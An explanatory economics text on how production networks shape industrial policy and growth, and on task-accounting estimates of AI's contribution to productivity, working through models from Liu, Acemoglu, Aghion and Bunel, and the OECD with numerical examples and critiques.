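A government that cannot remove distortions directly may be able to offset them with subsidies. *Industrial Policies in Production Networks* (Liu, 2019) shows that the best industry to subsidize is not necessarily the one with the largest distortions.

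In a hypothetical chain from iron to machines to textiles, iron makers use only labour, while machine and textile makers spend half of their costs on labour and half on the previous good. They must borrow to buy that good, which adds 20% to its price. Liu assumes that this extra payment covers real costs, such as the lender's work in monitoring the loan, so nobody earns it as profit.

Expensive credit leads textile makers to buy too few machines. Machine makers then need less iron, and they buy even less because they also have to borrow. Both shortfalls reduce iron sales, even though iron makers borrow nothing themselves.

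Liu measures the result with "distortion centrality", which is an industry's cost-based weight divided by the ratio of its sales to total wages. The cost-based weight measures the benefit of a subsidy to the industry, and sales determine the subsidy's cost.

| Industry | Cost-based weight | Sales / wages | Distortion centrality | Chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1 |
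| Machines | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| Textiles | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1.75 |

Each dollar that the government raises in taxes and spends on a small iron subsidy adds $1.27 to wages, a net gain of 27 cents. A dollar spent on textiles loses 12 cents. Distortion centrality averages 1 across industries, weighted by the labour they employ, so an equal subsidy for everyone achieves nothing. For small subsidies, the proportional gain in output is approximately

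Cov(ξ_i, s_i),

where ξ is distortion centrality and s is subsidy spending relative to the industry's value added. Subsidies help if the industries with high distortion centrality receive more.

A government would normally need to know the size of every distortion to use this formula. Liu finds that the exact sizes matter little in South Korea and China, because their industries form a fairly clear hierarchy from upstream to downstream. Different estimates of the distortions, and even random values, produced almost the same ranking of industries.

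South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973–1979 promoted industries such as steel, machinery and shipbuilding. Liu finds that the promoted sectors had significantly higher distortion centrality than the others. In China, private firms in sectors with high distortion centrality had better access to loans, lower interest rates and lower taxes, and state-owned firms were more common there. Using the covariance formula, Liu estimates that these policies raised China's aggregate efficiency by 6.7%.

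The 6.7% gain in the level of output was calculated from a model, not observed after the subsidies began. The formula is most reliable for small subsidies in an economy that has none, and China's were neither small nor new. A more recent study, described in VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency*, used data on Chinese firms from 2009 to 2020 and also found that preferential credit can raise productivity by improving allocation between sectors. It also uses a model to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

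Baqaee and Farhi object on theoretical grounds that Liu's measure of output excludes the payments that distortions create. Excluding them is appropriate if they cover wasted effort, but if they are profits that someone can spend, they belong in GDP. In that case, the effect of a subsidy also depends on how readily buyers replace one input with another.

### The case for targeting long chains

McNerney and colleagues conjecture that in some settings governments might do better to target industries with long production chains behind them. In the example, this would mean textiles, which Liu's measure ranks last. Real industries can meet both criteria, since a chemical plant may buy from many producers and supply many others.

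Liu's subsidies raise the level of output by correcting existing distortions, while the proposal to shift spending towards industries with longer chains could raise the growth rate, provided that producers keep improving at the same speed. But faster growth alone does not justify a subsidy, because pushing buyers towards these industries in an efficient economy would lower output at first, as with business services. McNerney and colleagues accept that their results do not justify intervention without a theory of distortions.

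Compounding markups could justify a subsidy. Suppose that a haircut carries one 20% markup and a car carries two, one on top of the other. An hour of work that costs 100 then produces haircuts worth 120 or cars worth 144, so moving some work from haircuts to cars raises the value of output. A subsidy for cars could bring about this shift if buyers are willing to switch. But if the extra 24 covers the real cost of arranging credit instead of adding to profits, the higher price of cars reflects resources actually used, and the argument for the subsidy no longer holds.

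## How supply links change and where improvements come from

The calculations so far take as given who buys from whom and how fast each producer improves, but both change over decades. *Endogenous Production Networks* (Acemoglu and Azar, 2020) gives the example of Karl Benz's first commercial car, which had a body of wood and steel. Carmakers now buy aluminium alloys, carbon fibre, sensors and software. When a producer changes its inputs, it changes which suppliers' future savings will reach it, and the new combination of inputs may itself be an improvement.

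### How a firm chooses its supplier

Oberfield (2018), in *A Theory of Input–Output Architecture*, models firms that each make one good from labour and exactly one other firm's good. Firms discover techniques at random. Each technique uses a particular supplier's good and has its own productivity, z, which measures how well that good suits the buyer. If the supplier can make q units for the cost of an hour's labour, the buyer can make

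z × q^α

units of its own good at that cost, where α is the percentage by which its output rises when it uses 1% more of the intermediate good. The buyer chooses the technique with the highest result.

Suppose a bakery can buy from a cheap mill (q = 4) whose flour suits its ovens fairly well (z = 1), or from an expensive mill (q = 1) whose flour suits them better (z = 1.5). If α is 0.5, the cheap flour yields 2 loaves for the cost of an hour's labour and the expensive flour yields 1.5, so the bakery buys the cheap flour. If α is 0.2, the cheap flour yields only 1.32 loaves while the expensive flour still yields 1.5, so the bakery pays more for the better match.

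When α is high, many buyers therefore choose the same low-cost firms, which become "star suppliers". Under the distribution of techniques that Oberfield assumes, the number of firms with at least n customers is proportional to n^(−1/α) when n is large. If α is 0.5, about a quarter as many firms have at least 200 customers as have at least 100. This pattern holds even if firms' costs are nearly the same, because when techniques differ less in productivity, suppliers' costs and the quality of matches both become more similar, and buyers make the same choices as before.

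A firm buys from a high-cost supplier only if the match is unusually good. In Oberfield's model, buyers' costs are therefore uncorrelated with the costs of the suppliers they choose. Someone comparing firms could wrongly conclude that cheap suppliers don't lower their buyers' costs.

Output grows as firms discover more techniques, because each can choose from more supply chains. If m measures the number of techniques and ζ is higher when they are more alike, output is proportional to

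m^(1/(ζ(1−α))).

With ζ = 4 and α = 0.5, doubling the number of techniques raises output by 41%, compared with 19% if firms used only labour. But steady growth requires the number of techniques to keep doubling.

### How new products can sustain growth

Acemoglu and Azar show how a slow trickle of new products could produce this doubling. In their model, an industry can use any set S of other industries' goods, and each set has its own productivity, A_i(S). If budget shares are fixed for each set and there are no markups, the price of the industry's good relative to wages satisfies

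log p_i = −log A_i(S) + Σ_(j in S) a_ji log p_j.

The industry chooses the set of inputs that gives the lowest price. Some other industries then add its cheaper good to their inputs, which lowers their own prices and may lead to further changes. In one example, no industry buys from any other at first. A small improvement then makes it worthwhile for one industry to use every other good, and within two more rounds all industries buy from one another.

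If there are n products, each industry can choose its inputs from 2^(n−1) sets of the other products, so one more product doubles the number of choices. The table shows how much this helps if the logarithm of each set's productivity is an independent random draw. The last two columns show how far above the average the best draw is expected to be, in standard deviations.

| Products | Sets of inputs for each industry | Best draw, exponential distribution | Best draw, normal distribution |
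|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 19.7 | 6.0 |

With the exponential distribution, every ten new products raise the best available productivity by the same 6.9 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 1%, each new product adds about 0.7%. With the normal distribution, exceptionally good sets are so rare that the gains shrink and growth fades.

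If the best available productivity grows at a rate D, the economy's long-run growth rate in the model is

g = D × 𝓛̄,

where 𝓛̄ is average chain length. This is the same growth formula as before, except that the arrival of new products now explains productivity growth. The new products don't have to make up much of their buyers' costs. The GPS component of the iPhone 3G cost $3.60, about 2% of the phone's total cost, but it made smartphones far more useful to taxi and delivery firms.

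The draws don't have to be independent. The best set of inputs also improves steadily if every useful new input adds the same percentage to productivity. The assumption that industries find the best set among hundreds of millions is more demanding. Acemoglu and Azar prove that growth dies out if industries can each compare their current set with only one randomly chosen alternative. But growth continues if a few industries search all the possibilities, because their improvements reach the others through prices.

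Markups can make the effect of new links much larger. Acemoglu and Azar simulated a 1% productivity gain in US computer and electronics manufacturing, with markups in every industry. The gain led industries to add 288 links and raised GDP by 0.72%, compared with 0.04% in a version with fixed links. When an industry is just about to add a supplier, doing so barely changes its costs. But if the new supplier charges a markup, the supplier's profits rise, which adds to GDP. The comparison is imperfect because the version with new links has 391 industries and the other has 84.

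### How much growth comes from new combinations

Acemoglu and Azar estimated the size of the effect by studying 488 US industries between 1987 and 2007. Industries that substantially changed their set of suppliers over five years had productivity growth 1.8% higher in that period (standard error 0.7%). Acemoglu and Azar calculate that new combinations of suppliers contributed 0.42 percentage points, or 40%, of the average productivity growth of 1.05% a year. Their highest estimate of this share is 64%.

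These shares look too high. A gain of 1.8% over five years is 0.36 percentage points a year, so the contribution could not reach 0.42 points even if every industry had changed its suppliers. The figures would be consistent only if the regression used annual growth rates, but Acemoglu and Azar say it used five-year changes. Without the computer industries, the estimated gain falls to 1.1% (standard error 0.6%). Causation could also run the other way, because an industry that improves for another reason may then start using new inputs. Acemoglu and Azar call the exercise illustrative.

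Firms probably don't consider every possible input. Carvalho and Voigtländer (2014), in *Input Diffusion and the Evolution of Production Networks*, propose that the maker of a new product starts with a few essential suppliers and then looks at the inputs those suppliers use. It adopts some of these inputs, weighing the benefit of more variety against the cost of adapting them. For example, a drone maker that buys motors might learn about the magnets inside them and start buying magnets for other parts.

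US data fit this account. Carvalho and Voigtländer found that an industry one standard deviation closer to an input in the 1967 production network was a third to a half more likely to adopt it over the next four decades. Closeness may partly reflect similar technology. Industries that work with metal, for example, are likely to need the same new tools whether or not they learn about them from suppliers. In either case, the current network helps predict future links. If firms search for inputs only nearby in the network, new products give each industry fewer additional choices than Acemoglu and Azar assume.

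### How quickly supply patterns change

Industry tables show few new links because most industries already buy from most others. In a US table with 61 industries, the average industry had just under 50 suppliers in 1963 and more than 57 in 1996. Most of the change in such tables is therefore a shift in spending among existing suppliers.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *Persistence and Change in National Production Networks*, measured how fast this pattern changes. They rescaled each country's table of domestic purchases so that all industries had the same total sales and total purchases. This removes the effects of industry size and of price changes common to all buyers, and leaves the pattern of who supplies whom. They then used older tables to predict newer ones. A prediction error of 10% means a tenth of the rescaled purchases are in the wrong cells.

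The table compares the results of two methods for 25 economies that had a national table every year from 2000 to 2020. One method uses a country's own latest table, and the other averages the earlier tables of the five most similar economies.

| Years ahead | Error of own latest table | Error of five most similar economies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 24.4% |
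| 10 | 21.2% | 25.0% |

The error in predictions from an old table grows roughly with the square root of the table's age, as expected if yearly changes accumulate without a consistent direction. The latest table predicts better than the average of the last five, so countries don't seem to return to a fixed pattern. After ten years, a country's own table predicts only slightly better than the tables of similar countries.

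This drift is compatible with the stable chain lengths that the cross-country growth regressions rely on. Chain length depends heavily on the share of its budget that an industry spends on intermediate goods, and Liu and Lin's rescaling removes that share. If a bakery keeps spending half its budget on inputs but switches from wheat flour to rye flour, its supply pattern changes, but its chain length stays the same as long as both flours have equally long chains. Liu and Lin also had to leave out machinery, motor vehicles, refining and mining, so their results don't show how quickly suppliers change in some of the manufacturing industries with the longest chains.

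Industry tables also hide differences between firms. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2024) examined 1.1 million supply links among 243,399 Hungarian firms. Two firms in the same industry typically made only about a fifth of their purchases from the same industries, and a similar share of their sales to the same industries. In a simulation of the early COVID-19 pandemic, using industry data instead of firm data understated lost output by up to 37%. The error should be smaller for gradual improvements, since Hulten's theorem requires only the improving firm's sales. But an industry table may still be wrong about which buyers get the savings.

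### Why recent tables need caution

Many countries do not publish an input-output table every year, so the compilers of international databases estimate the missing ones. The OECD's 2025 edition covers 80 economies from 1995 to 2022, but little more than half of its 2,240 yearly tables are based on a national table for that year. The OECD says it estimates some of the others from the country's tables for nearby years. Where it lacks industry detail, it starts from the average production structure of other countries.

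Liu and Lin found that most of the estimated tables are close to a single cross-country template. Between 1995 and 2020, this was true of 88% of tables without a national source, compared with 3.6% of tables with one. Kazakhstan, for example, had a national table for 2018 but not for 2017 or 2019. Its distance from the template was 9% in 2017, 42% in 2018 and 10% in 2019.

The problem is greatest in recent years, because national tables often appear three or more years late. The number of economies close to the template rose from 29 in 2019 to 67 in 2022. In the OECD data, the US construction industry bought less than 0.1% of its domestic inputs from itself every year from 1997 to 2021, but 15% in 2022. Countries' production patterns also appear to become much more alike after 2019. Eurostat's tables, which fill gaps mainly with each country's own earlier data, don't show this convergence.

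Researchers can still use recent OECD tables to compare national average chain lengths, but should be wary of using them to test whether prices fall faster in industries with longer chains. The template mainly affects which industries supply which, and barely changes how much each industry buys. In 2022 the average domestic output multiplier across 42 economies was 1.564 in the OECD data and 1.563 in Eurostat's. But the correlation between the two databases' rankings of industries by multiplier fell from about 0.8 before 2021 to 0.72.

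Even before 2021, switching databases changed industry rankings about as much as using a table eight years out of date. McNerney and colleagues used data from a third database, which Liu and Lin did not examine, and that data ended before the recent surge in template tables.

If a national table is missing, an older one from the same country is usually a better substitute than the template. For the 25 economies with yearly tables, the template's error was 24.4%, and a country's own table had a larger error only once it was about fifteen years old. But using an old table makes the network appear more stable than it is. Liu and Lin had no access to the OECD's working files and inferred its methods from its documentation and patterns in the data, so they can't say exactly how it filled each gap. They recommend checking the OECD's list of national sources and treating the last two years of any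 edition as provisional.

### How ideas spread between industries

Producers also improve by learning from one another, which input-output tables do not record. Oberfield cites research from the 1980s which found that about three quarters of innovations are for use outside the innovating firm's sector. Many of these reach other sectors as goods, such as a better soil sensor sold to farmers. Knowledge can also spread between firms that do not trade with each other, as when a bicycle maker learns a welding method from an aircraft factory.

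Ideas spread differently from goods. In the price equation, cost savings pass only from suppliers to buyers, but a buyer can also teach its supplier a better method. Any number of firms can use the same welding method at once, whereas a tonne of steel can go to only one buyer.

The two routes also affect productivity differently. The farm benefits from the sensor maker's improvement through a lower price, while the welding method raises the bicycle maker's own productivity.

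Patent citations partly show how ideas spread. In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr used 1.8 million US patents to trace which technical fields build on which others. Fields produced more patents after 1995 if the fields they built on had produced more patents beforehand. This supports the idea that research in one field helps others, although growing demand for related products could also increase patenting in all the fields involved. Many improvements, such as better ways of organising work, are also not patented.

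In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021), Ernest Liu and Song Ma show that a government seeking faster long-run growth should direct more research towards fields that many others build on, directly or indirectly. The argument is weaker for countries that learn a lot from foreign research. The fields that deserve more research may differ from the industries that merit subsidies in Liu's earlier work, because an industry can supply many others with goods without supplying them with many ideas.

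### Does the production network drive growth?

According to the growth formula, growth is zero if no producer improves, whether the average chain length is 1.5 or 4. A fixed production network can only amplify improvements that producers make, so in this sense it is misleading to call the network a driver of growth.

When supply links can change, new combinations of inputs can also raise productivity. But in Acemoglu and Azar's model, if new products stopped arriving, industries would settle on the best available combinations and growth would end. In one version of the model, firms create new products by combining existing ones, and the growth rate is proportional to the number of new products created each year. A technology that speeds up invention, as AI may do, could therefore raise growth even if production chains stayed the same length.

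## Estimating AI's effect on productivity from gains in single tasks

AI may speed up invention, but it also saves time in work that people already do, such as answering customers or writing reports. Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity start from these savings. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, cite forecasts that AI will add from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. They call the usual forecasting method "task accounting".

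### From one task to the whole economy

If letter-writing accounts for 1% of all costs in the economy and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the economy saves 0.3%. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, shows that the effect on GDP follows from a version of Hulten's theorem as long as AI works by lowering the cost of tasks. Over ten years,

productivity gain = exposed share × adopted share × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs.

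The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with, and the adopted share is the part of those tasks where using AI will be profitable. The last factor converts savings on labour costs into savings on total costs.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and replaced three of Acemoglu's four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Aghion and Bunel's range |
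|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Adopted share | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| **Gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **0.7–12.4%** |
| **Gain per year (percentage points)** | **0.07** | **0.68** | **0.07–1.24** |

The second estimate is almost ten times the first. The higher exposed share triples the result, the higher adopted share roughly doubles it, and the larger saving raises it by about half.

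Acemoglu's exposed share comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which work tasks a language model could complete in half the time or less. Aghion and Bunel instead use a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looks at the abilities jobs require and finds about 60% of US work exposed. This is the most doubtful of their changes, because a broader measure probably includes tasks where AI helps less, yet they apply the savings found in experiments on writing, programming and customer service to every exposed task.

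Their case on adoption is stronger. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how often computer vision would pay for itself in US firms at current costs. Using that figure for a ten-year forecast assumes that costs stop falling. The share would rise to about 50% within ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they halved every year. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, cite evidence that the cost of AI models of a given quality fell by about 80% over two years, or roughly 55% a year. An adopted share of 80% would raise Aghion and Bunel's central estimate to 1.09 points a year. But firms also have to prepare data, train staff and reorganise work, and these costs may not fall nearly as fast.

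Acemoglu estimated the saving by averaging two experiments, which found gains of 14% in customer service and 40% in professional writing. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for customer service because agents became more productive after a few months with the tool. They also included a study in which programmers gained 56%.

Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. Electricity raised labour productivity growth in Europe by about 1.3 points a year in the 1920s, and computers raised it in the United States by about 0.8 points between 1996 and 2007. Both accelerations ended. US productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year and then fell to 1.0%. They expect AI's effect on existing work to fade in the same way once every firm has adopted it, because a cost saving raises the level of output only once.

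The formula leaves out new products and research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu draws conclusions about AI's whole economic impact after setting aside the channels that could matter most. Growth models in which AI automates research, such as the one in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), address a different question, so a low estimate from task accounting does not refute them.

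### Whether supply links add to the gain

Neither calculation includes a network multiplier. Both start from savings on labour, so the estimates should not be scaled up by the ratio of US gross output to GDP, which is about 1.72.

Suppose that value added is half of an industry's sales and consists entirely of wages, and that AI cuts the industry's labour costs by 10%. The saving is 5% of sales. The industry's Domar weight is twice its share of GDP, so Hulten's theorem gives

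5% × (2 × share of GDP) = 10% × share of GDP.

Multiplying the full 10% by the Domar weight would count the saving twice.

The two-industry economy shows the same thing. It uses labour worth 90, of which 50 is in finished goods and 40 in materials. If AI saves 10% of the labour in both industries, the economy can make the same goods with labour worth 81. Multiplying the saving by 1.67 would give 16.7%, which is more labour than AI has saved. Productivity on gross output rises by 5% in finished goods and 8% in materials, and the price equation then gives a 10% fall in both prices. Supply links still carry gains between the industries, and half of the fall in the price of finished goods comes from cheaper materials, but the total saving is still 10%.

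In *AI and productivity* (2025), Jonathan Haskel derives the general rule that the productivity gain equals the labour saving multiplied by the industry's wage bill as a share of GDP. He uses it to explain a calculation by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in which AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and cognitive work makes up 60% of value added, so output rises by 18%. Acemoglu uses the same method, but in his calculation the labour costs that AI lowers make up only 2.6% of GDP.

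The calculation does need a multiplier if AI also makes purchased inputs go further, for example by helping a factory waste less steel. The table shows how much this matters in an economy where 40% of every industry's tasks are exposed to AI, firms adopt it for 40% of those, and the gain in each task where it is adopted is 30%. Multiplying the three percentages gives a gain of 4.8% over ten years.

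| What goes 4.8% further | Multiply by | Gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Labour and capital | 1 | 0.48 |
| Labour, capital and intermediate goods | 1.72 | 0.83 |

The same experiments can therefore support estimates that differ by a factor of three. The experiments measured how much workers produced or how long they took, so they directly support only the first row. The second row is reasonable if staff who finish sooner also free up computers and desks. The third is plausible for a consultancy that rents its offices and pays for software by the user, but much less plausible for a carmaker, which needs as much steel as before.

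Kuusi (2025) modelled the Finnish economy in *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* and found that generative AI would add less than 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in the baseline scenarios and more than 1 percentage point with greater automation. Kuusi also reports significant multiplier effects from input-output links. These effects add to the total only if the initial industry gains cover purchased inputs as well as labour and capital.

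Including the effect of investment does not count any saving twice, because new machines add to output. As in the one-good economy with capital, people invest part of their higher income, and output per hour rises further. This raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.07 points of productivity growth to about 0.12 points of labour productivity growth. Forecasts of labour productivity are therefore higher than forecasts of productivity, even when both assume the same gains from AI.

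### The OECD's industry estimates

Acemoglu's formula treats the economy as a single list of tasks. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, calculated a separate gain for each industry and then added the gains up with a model that includes input-output links. Each industry's gain over ten years is

task gain × share of the industry's tasks exposed to AI × adoption rate.

They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual US productivity growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The scenarios differ mainly in how many firms adopt AI and how many tasks it can help with. In the low scenario, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, about the same share as used electricity ten years after the electric motor became practical. In the high scenario, 40% do, as with computers, and better software lets AI help with more tasks.

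All these scenarios assume a task gain of 30%. The later *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* by the same economists bases this figure on seven studies with an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the three studies of programming. Some of the studies report how much more people produced and others how much less time they took. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a 40% cut in time means 67% more output per hour. When all are converted to output per hour, the seven gains average about 55%, and the four outside programming average about 41%.

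These studies suggest that 30% is a cautious estimate of the gain in output per hour. It also looks low given the definition of exposure, because halving the time a task takes would double output per hour. But Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings are judgements about what AI could do, while the experiments measured what workers achieved with it.

It is less clear how cautious the total is. Filippucci and colleagues list an input-output multiplier as an addition to the direct effect of higher productivity in each industry. In the equations they presented in 2025 (Filippucci, Gal and Schief's slides on *Miracle or Myth*), productivity raises the output from purchased inputs as well as from labour and capital, as in the last row of the table above. *AI Meets Trade* defends applying time savings this broadly on the grounds that workers also use computers and office space. That justifies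 including capital, but not purchased inputs such as steel or flour. If the 2024 totals contain a full multiplier of 1.72, removing it would lower them to roughly 0.15 to 0.35 points a year. The right correction is probably smaller, because much of the gain arises in services, where staff who work faster also get more out of some purchased inputs.

Newer estimates are higher. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) studied 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth. An OECD study of the G7, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimates 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth for highly exposed countries. The OECD study used updated adoption paths, and faster adoption probably also explains much of the increase in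 the 2026 figure.

The gains differ greatly between industries. In the projections for OECD countries in *AI Meets Trade*, productivity rises over ten years by as little as 1% in farming, fishing and wood products, and by more than 10% in finance, telecommunications, IT and professional services. The gap comes mainly from exposure to AI, which is 52% in IT services but only 10–20% in construction. The gains also differ greatly between countries, because their mix of industries and rates of adoption differ. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per head, with the United States near the top. If adoption instead follows the path of mobile phones and reaches about 60% in leading countries, the gains are on average about 50% larger.

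Filippucci and colleagues also traced these gains through trade between 76 economies. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in some Latin American and central and eastern European countries. However, a country gains little if it is the only one that does not adopt AI, because foreign competitors also push down the prices of its exports.

### When cost disease matters

AI could cause cost disease if it speeds up legal advice but not house building. Filippucci and colleagues find that the effect stays small if buyers respond strongly enough to lower prices, or if labour and capital can move freely between industries.

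A simple example shows why one of the two is enough. Suppose AI raises productivity by 20% in industries that make up 30% of the economy and has no effect elsewhere. The table shows how much total output rises, using a model from the appendix in which labour is the only input.

| Elasticity of substitution between industries' goods | Workers can move | Workers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
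| 0.5 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 3.1% |

Cost disease removes nearly half of the gain in the bottom right-hand cell and very little elsewhere. If clients want hardly any more legal advice and lawyers can't change jobs, the additional advice is worth little. Workers can use the time AI saves to produce something people want more if some lawyers can become nurses or builders. Moving workers into slow-improving industries lowers measured average productivity growth, but preventing them from moving would make the economy poorer.

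Baqaee and Farhi put the elasticity between final goods at 0.9, and *AI Meets Trade* sets it at 1, so household demand would cause little cost disease in either model. Over a few years, the larger risk is that workers cannot change occupations quickly. The pessimistic scenarios from 2024 illustrate what could go wrong if demand is very inelastic and neither labour nor capital can move, but these assumptions are harsher than most estimates would support. Filippucci and colleagues also find that the total gain is larger if AI is combined with robots, because manual work then becomes more productive too.

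US computer and electronics manufacturing is an extreme historical case. According to Filippucci and colleagues, its productivity rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while its share of value added fell only from 2.2% to 1.7%. With an elasticity of 0.5 and mobile workers, the share would have fallen to about 0.7% if productivity elsewhere had stayed constant. Demand for computers evidently kept pace fairly well with productivity, although foreign trade also affected the industry's share. Productivity in the industry was growing by about 20% a year, so even this half-point decline in its share lowered the economy's annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points by the end of the period.

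AI may also benefit industries that barely use it. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, published by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements in 2024, models an economy in which AI permanently raises productivity by a different amount in each industry. In the model, output, consumption and investment all rise significantly. In a later version, Aldasoro and colleagues report that an industry's exposure to AI has little correlation with how much its output grows in the long run. For example, a builder whose own work AI cannot speed up may still pay less for design and accounting, and may find more customers because other people have become richer.

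### Forecasts built on older AI models

Many of the inputs to these estimates predate the AI systems that firms now use. The seven experiments behind the 30% task gain took place between 2020 and 2023. The customer service study, which Acemoglu uses, as do Aghion and Bunel, tested a tool from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The exposure ratings describe language models as of 2023, and the broader version adds only software that developers could build on those models. Svanberg and colleagues' figure for profitable adoption concerns computer vision.

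*AI Meets Trade*, from March 2026, takes its adoption data from 2024 surveys but keeps the 2023 exposure ratings. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so both the exposed share and the saving per task are probably too low for a forecast of the next ten years. The share of businesses using AI also grew by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States, according to official figures. Filippucci and colleagues note that adoption would reach about 60% in ten years if it continued on this path, but this is their fast scenario, not their central one.

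Because the inputs are multiplied together, changing several of them can change the estimate a lot. In the example with 40% exposure, 40% adoption and a 30% task gain, the estimate from labour savings alone was 0.27 points a year. If all three inputs were 60%, it would be 1.2 points. These are not measured values, but they show that a forecast can be several times too low even if no single input is far off.

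These estimates could also be too high, because experiments often test tasks that suit AI and many firms have struggled to move beyond pilot projects. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a review by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found average gains of 15–30% in real workplaces, somewhat below those in the seven studies.

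National accounts provide a way to estimate AI's effect without judging tasks one by one. Bontadini and colleagues found that software, including the research to develop it, accounted for about half of the 2% annual growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. Extending recent trends in software and other knowledge-based investment, they expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. But much of the software was not AI, and most of the period came before the spread of chatbots, so the past contribution of software is an upper limit on what AI had contributed through software.

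Using recent data on working hours, The Economist multiplies the increase in time that people spend working with generative AI by the efficiency gain. It estimates that this added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. The Economist calls this estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to productive use. Even at half that rate, the United States would reach the 0.7% gain that Acemoglu estimates for ten years in about three to six years.

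## AI as a supplier to other industries, and the tasks that hold growth back

A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions is at the end of a long supply chain. Chip makers and power companies supply data centres, which sell computing to the developers of AI models. Software firms build the models into products, and the bank buys those products. The chain also contains loops, because chip designers buy software and AI developers use their own models to write code.

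### Where prices fall and where supply is short

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds every year. Another estimate, which covers more stages of development, is nine tenths. Developers have still bought more computing because they keep training more ambitious models. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

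Supply is tighter in the physical part of the chain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names chip fabrication, power grid expansion and the connections between chips as possible limits on further progress. Local opposition is another possible limit. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

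Better chips alone cannot remove these limits. If chips make up 60% of a data centre's costs, even free chips would make computing only 60% cheaper, because power, land and buildings would cost as much as before. Chips that use less power per calculation allow larger savings, but a shortage of grid connections can still hold back the whole supply chain.

A large fall in the price of AI may save its users little at first. Suppose a software firm spends 10% of its budget on AI models, a bank spends 5% of its budget on the firm's software, and models of a given quality halve in price each year. If both keep buying the same quantities and the software firm passes on its savings, the software firm's costs fall by 5% in the first year and the bank's by 0.25%. The software firm saves another 2.5% in the second year and 1.25% in the third, but never more than 10% altogether. Larger gains require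 firms to use much more AI, and to use it in place of something expensive.

### What the national accounts record

The US national accounts don't record AI separately, and spending on it is spread across software, computers, data and purchased services. In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to track AI with existing data. They divide the economy into an industry that produces AI and industries that use it, then look at the annual cost of using AI and the share of income that goes to AI's owners.

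The annual cost of using a piece of AI capital is

price × (required return + wear + yearly rate of price decline).

The last term accounts for the value an owner loses each year as the asset gets cheaper. (The draft prints this term with a minus sign, but its definitions give a plus.) For example, if a system costs 100, wears out at 25% a year and falls in price by 20% a year, and its owner requires a 5% return, it costs 50 to use in the first year. A new system bought a year later costs 40 to use in its first year. Under competition, the rent therefore falls as fast as the purchase price, so statisticians can measure the fall in purchase price from what customers pay for AI services.

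Measures of AI prices have to adjust for quality. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the model improves enough to do 25% more useful work, the same amount of work gets 20% cheaper. No official price index captures this. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index that does, and the price decline alone suggested extensive use of AI in the years ahead.

As AI gets cheaper relative to wages, its owners' share of income rises if AI and labour are substitutes and falls if they are complements. Computers have behaved like complements. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now have vastly more computing power. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates of how firms substitute between inputs give a less optimistic picture of AI than the price index does. The estimates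 suggest that firms have not yet invested enough in reorganising their work, and that other tasks limit what AI can add.

Cloud computing makes both measures harder to interpret. If a bank buys its own servers and software, the purchase counts as investment and the resulting income counts as the bank's. If it rents them from a cloud company, the rent counts as spending on intermediate goods and the income counts as the software industry's. GDP is much the same in both cases, but gross output is higher when the bank rents, as it was when the cheesemaker sold the cellar. A growing cloud industry can therefore lengthen measured production chains without any change in how banks work. It can also make AI appear confined to software firms when other industries use it too.

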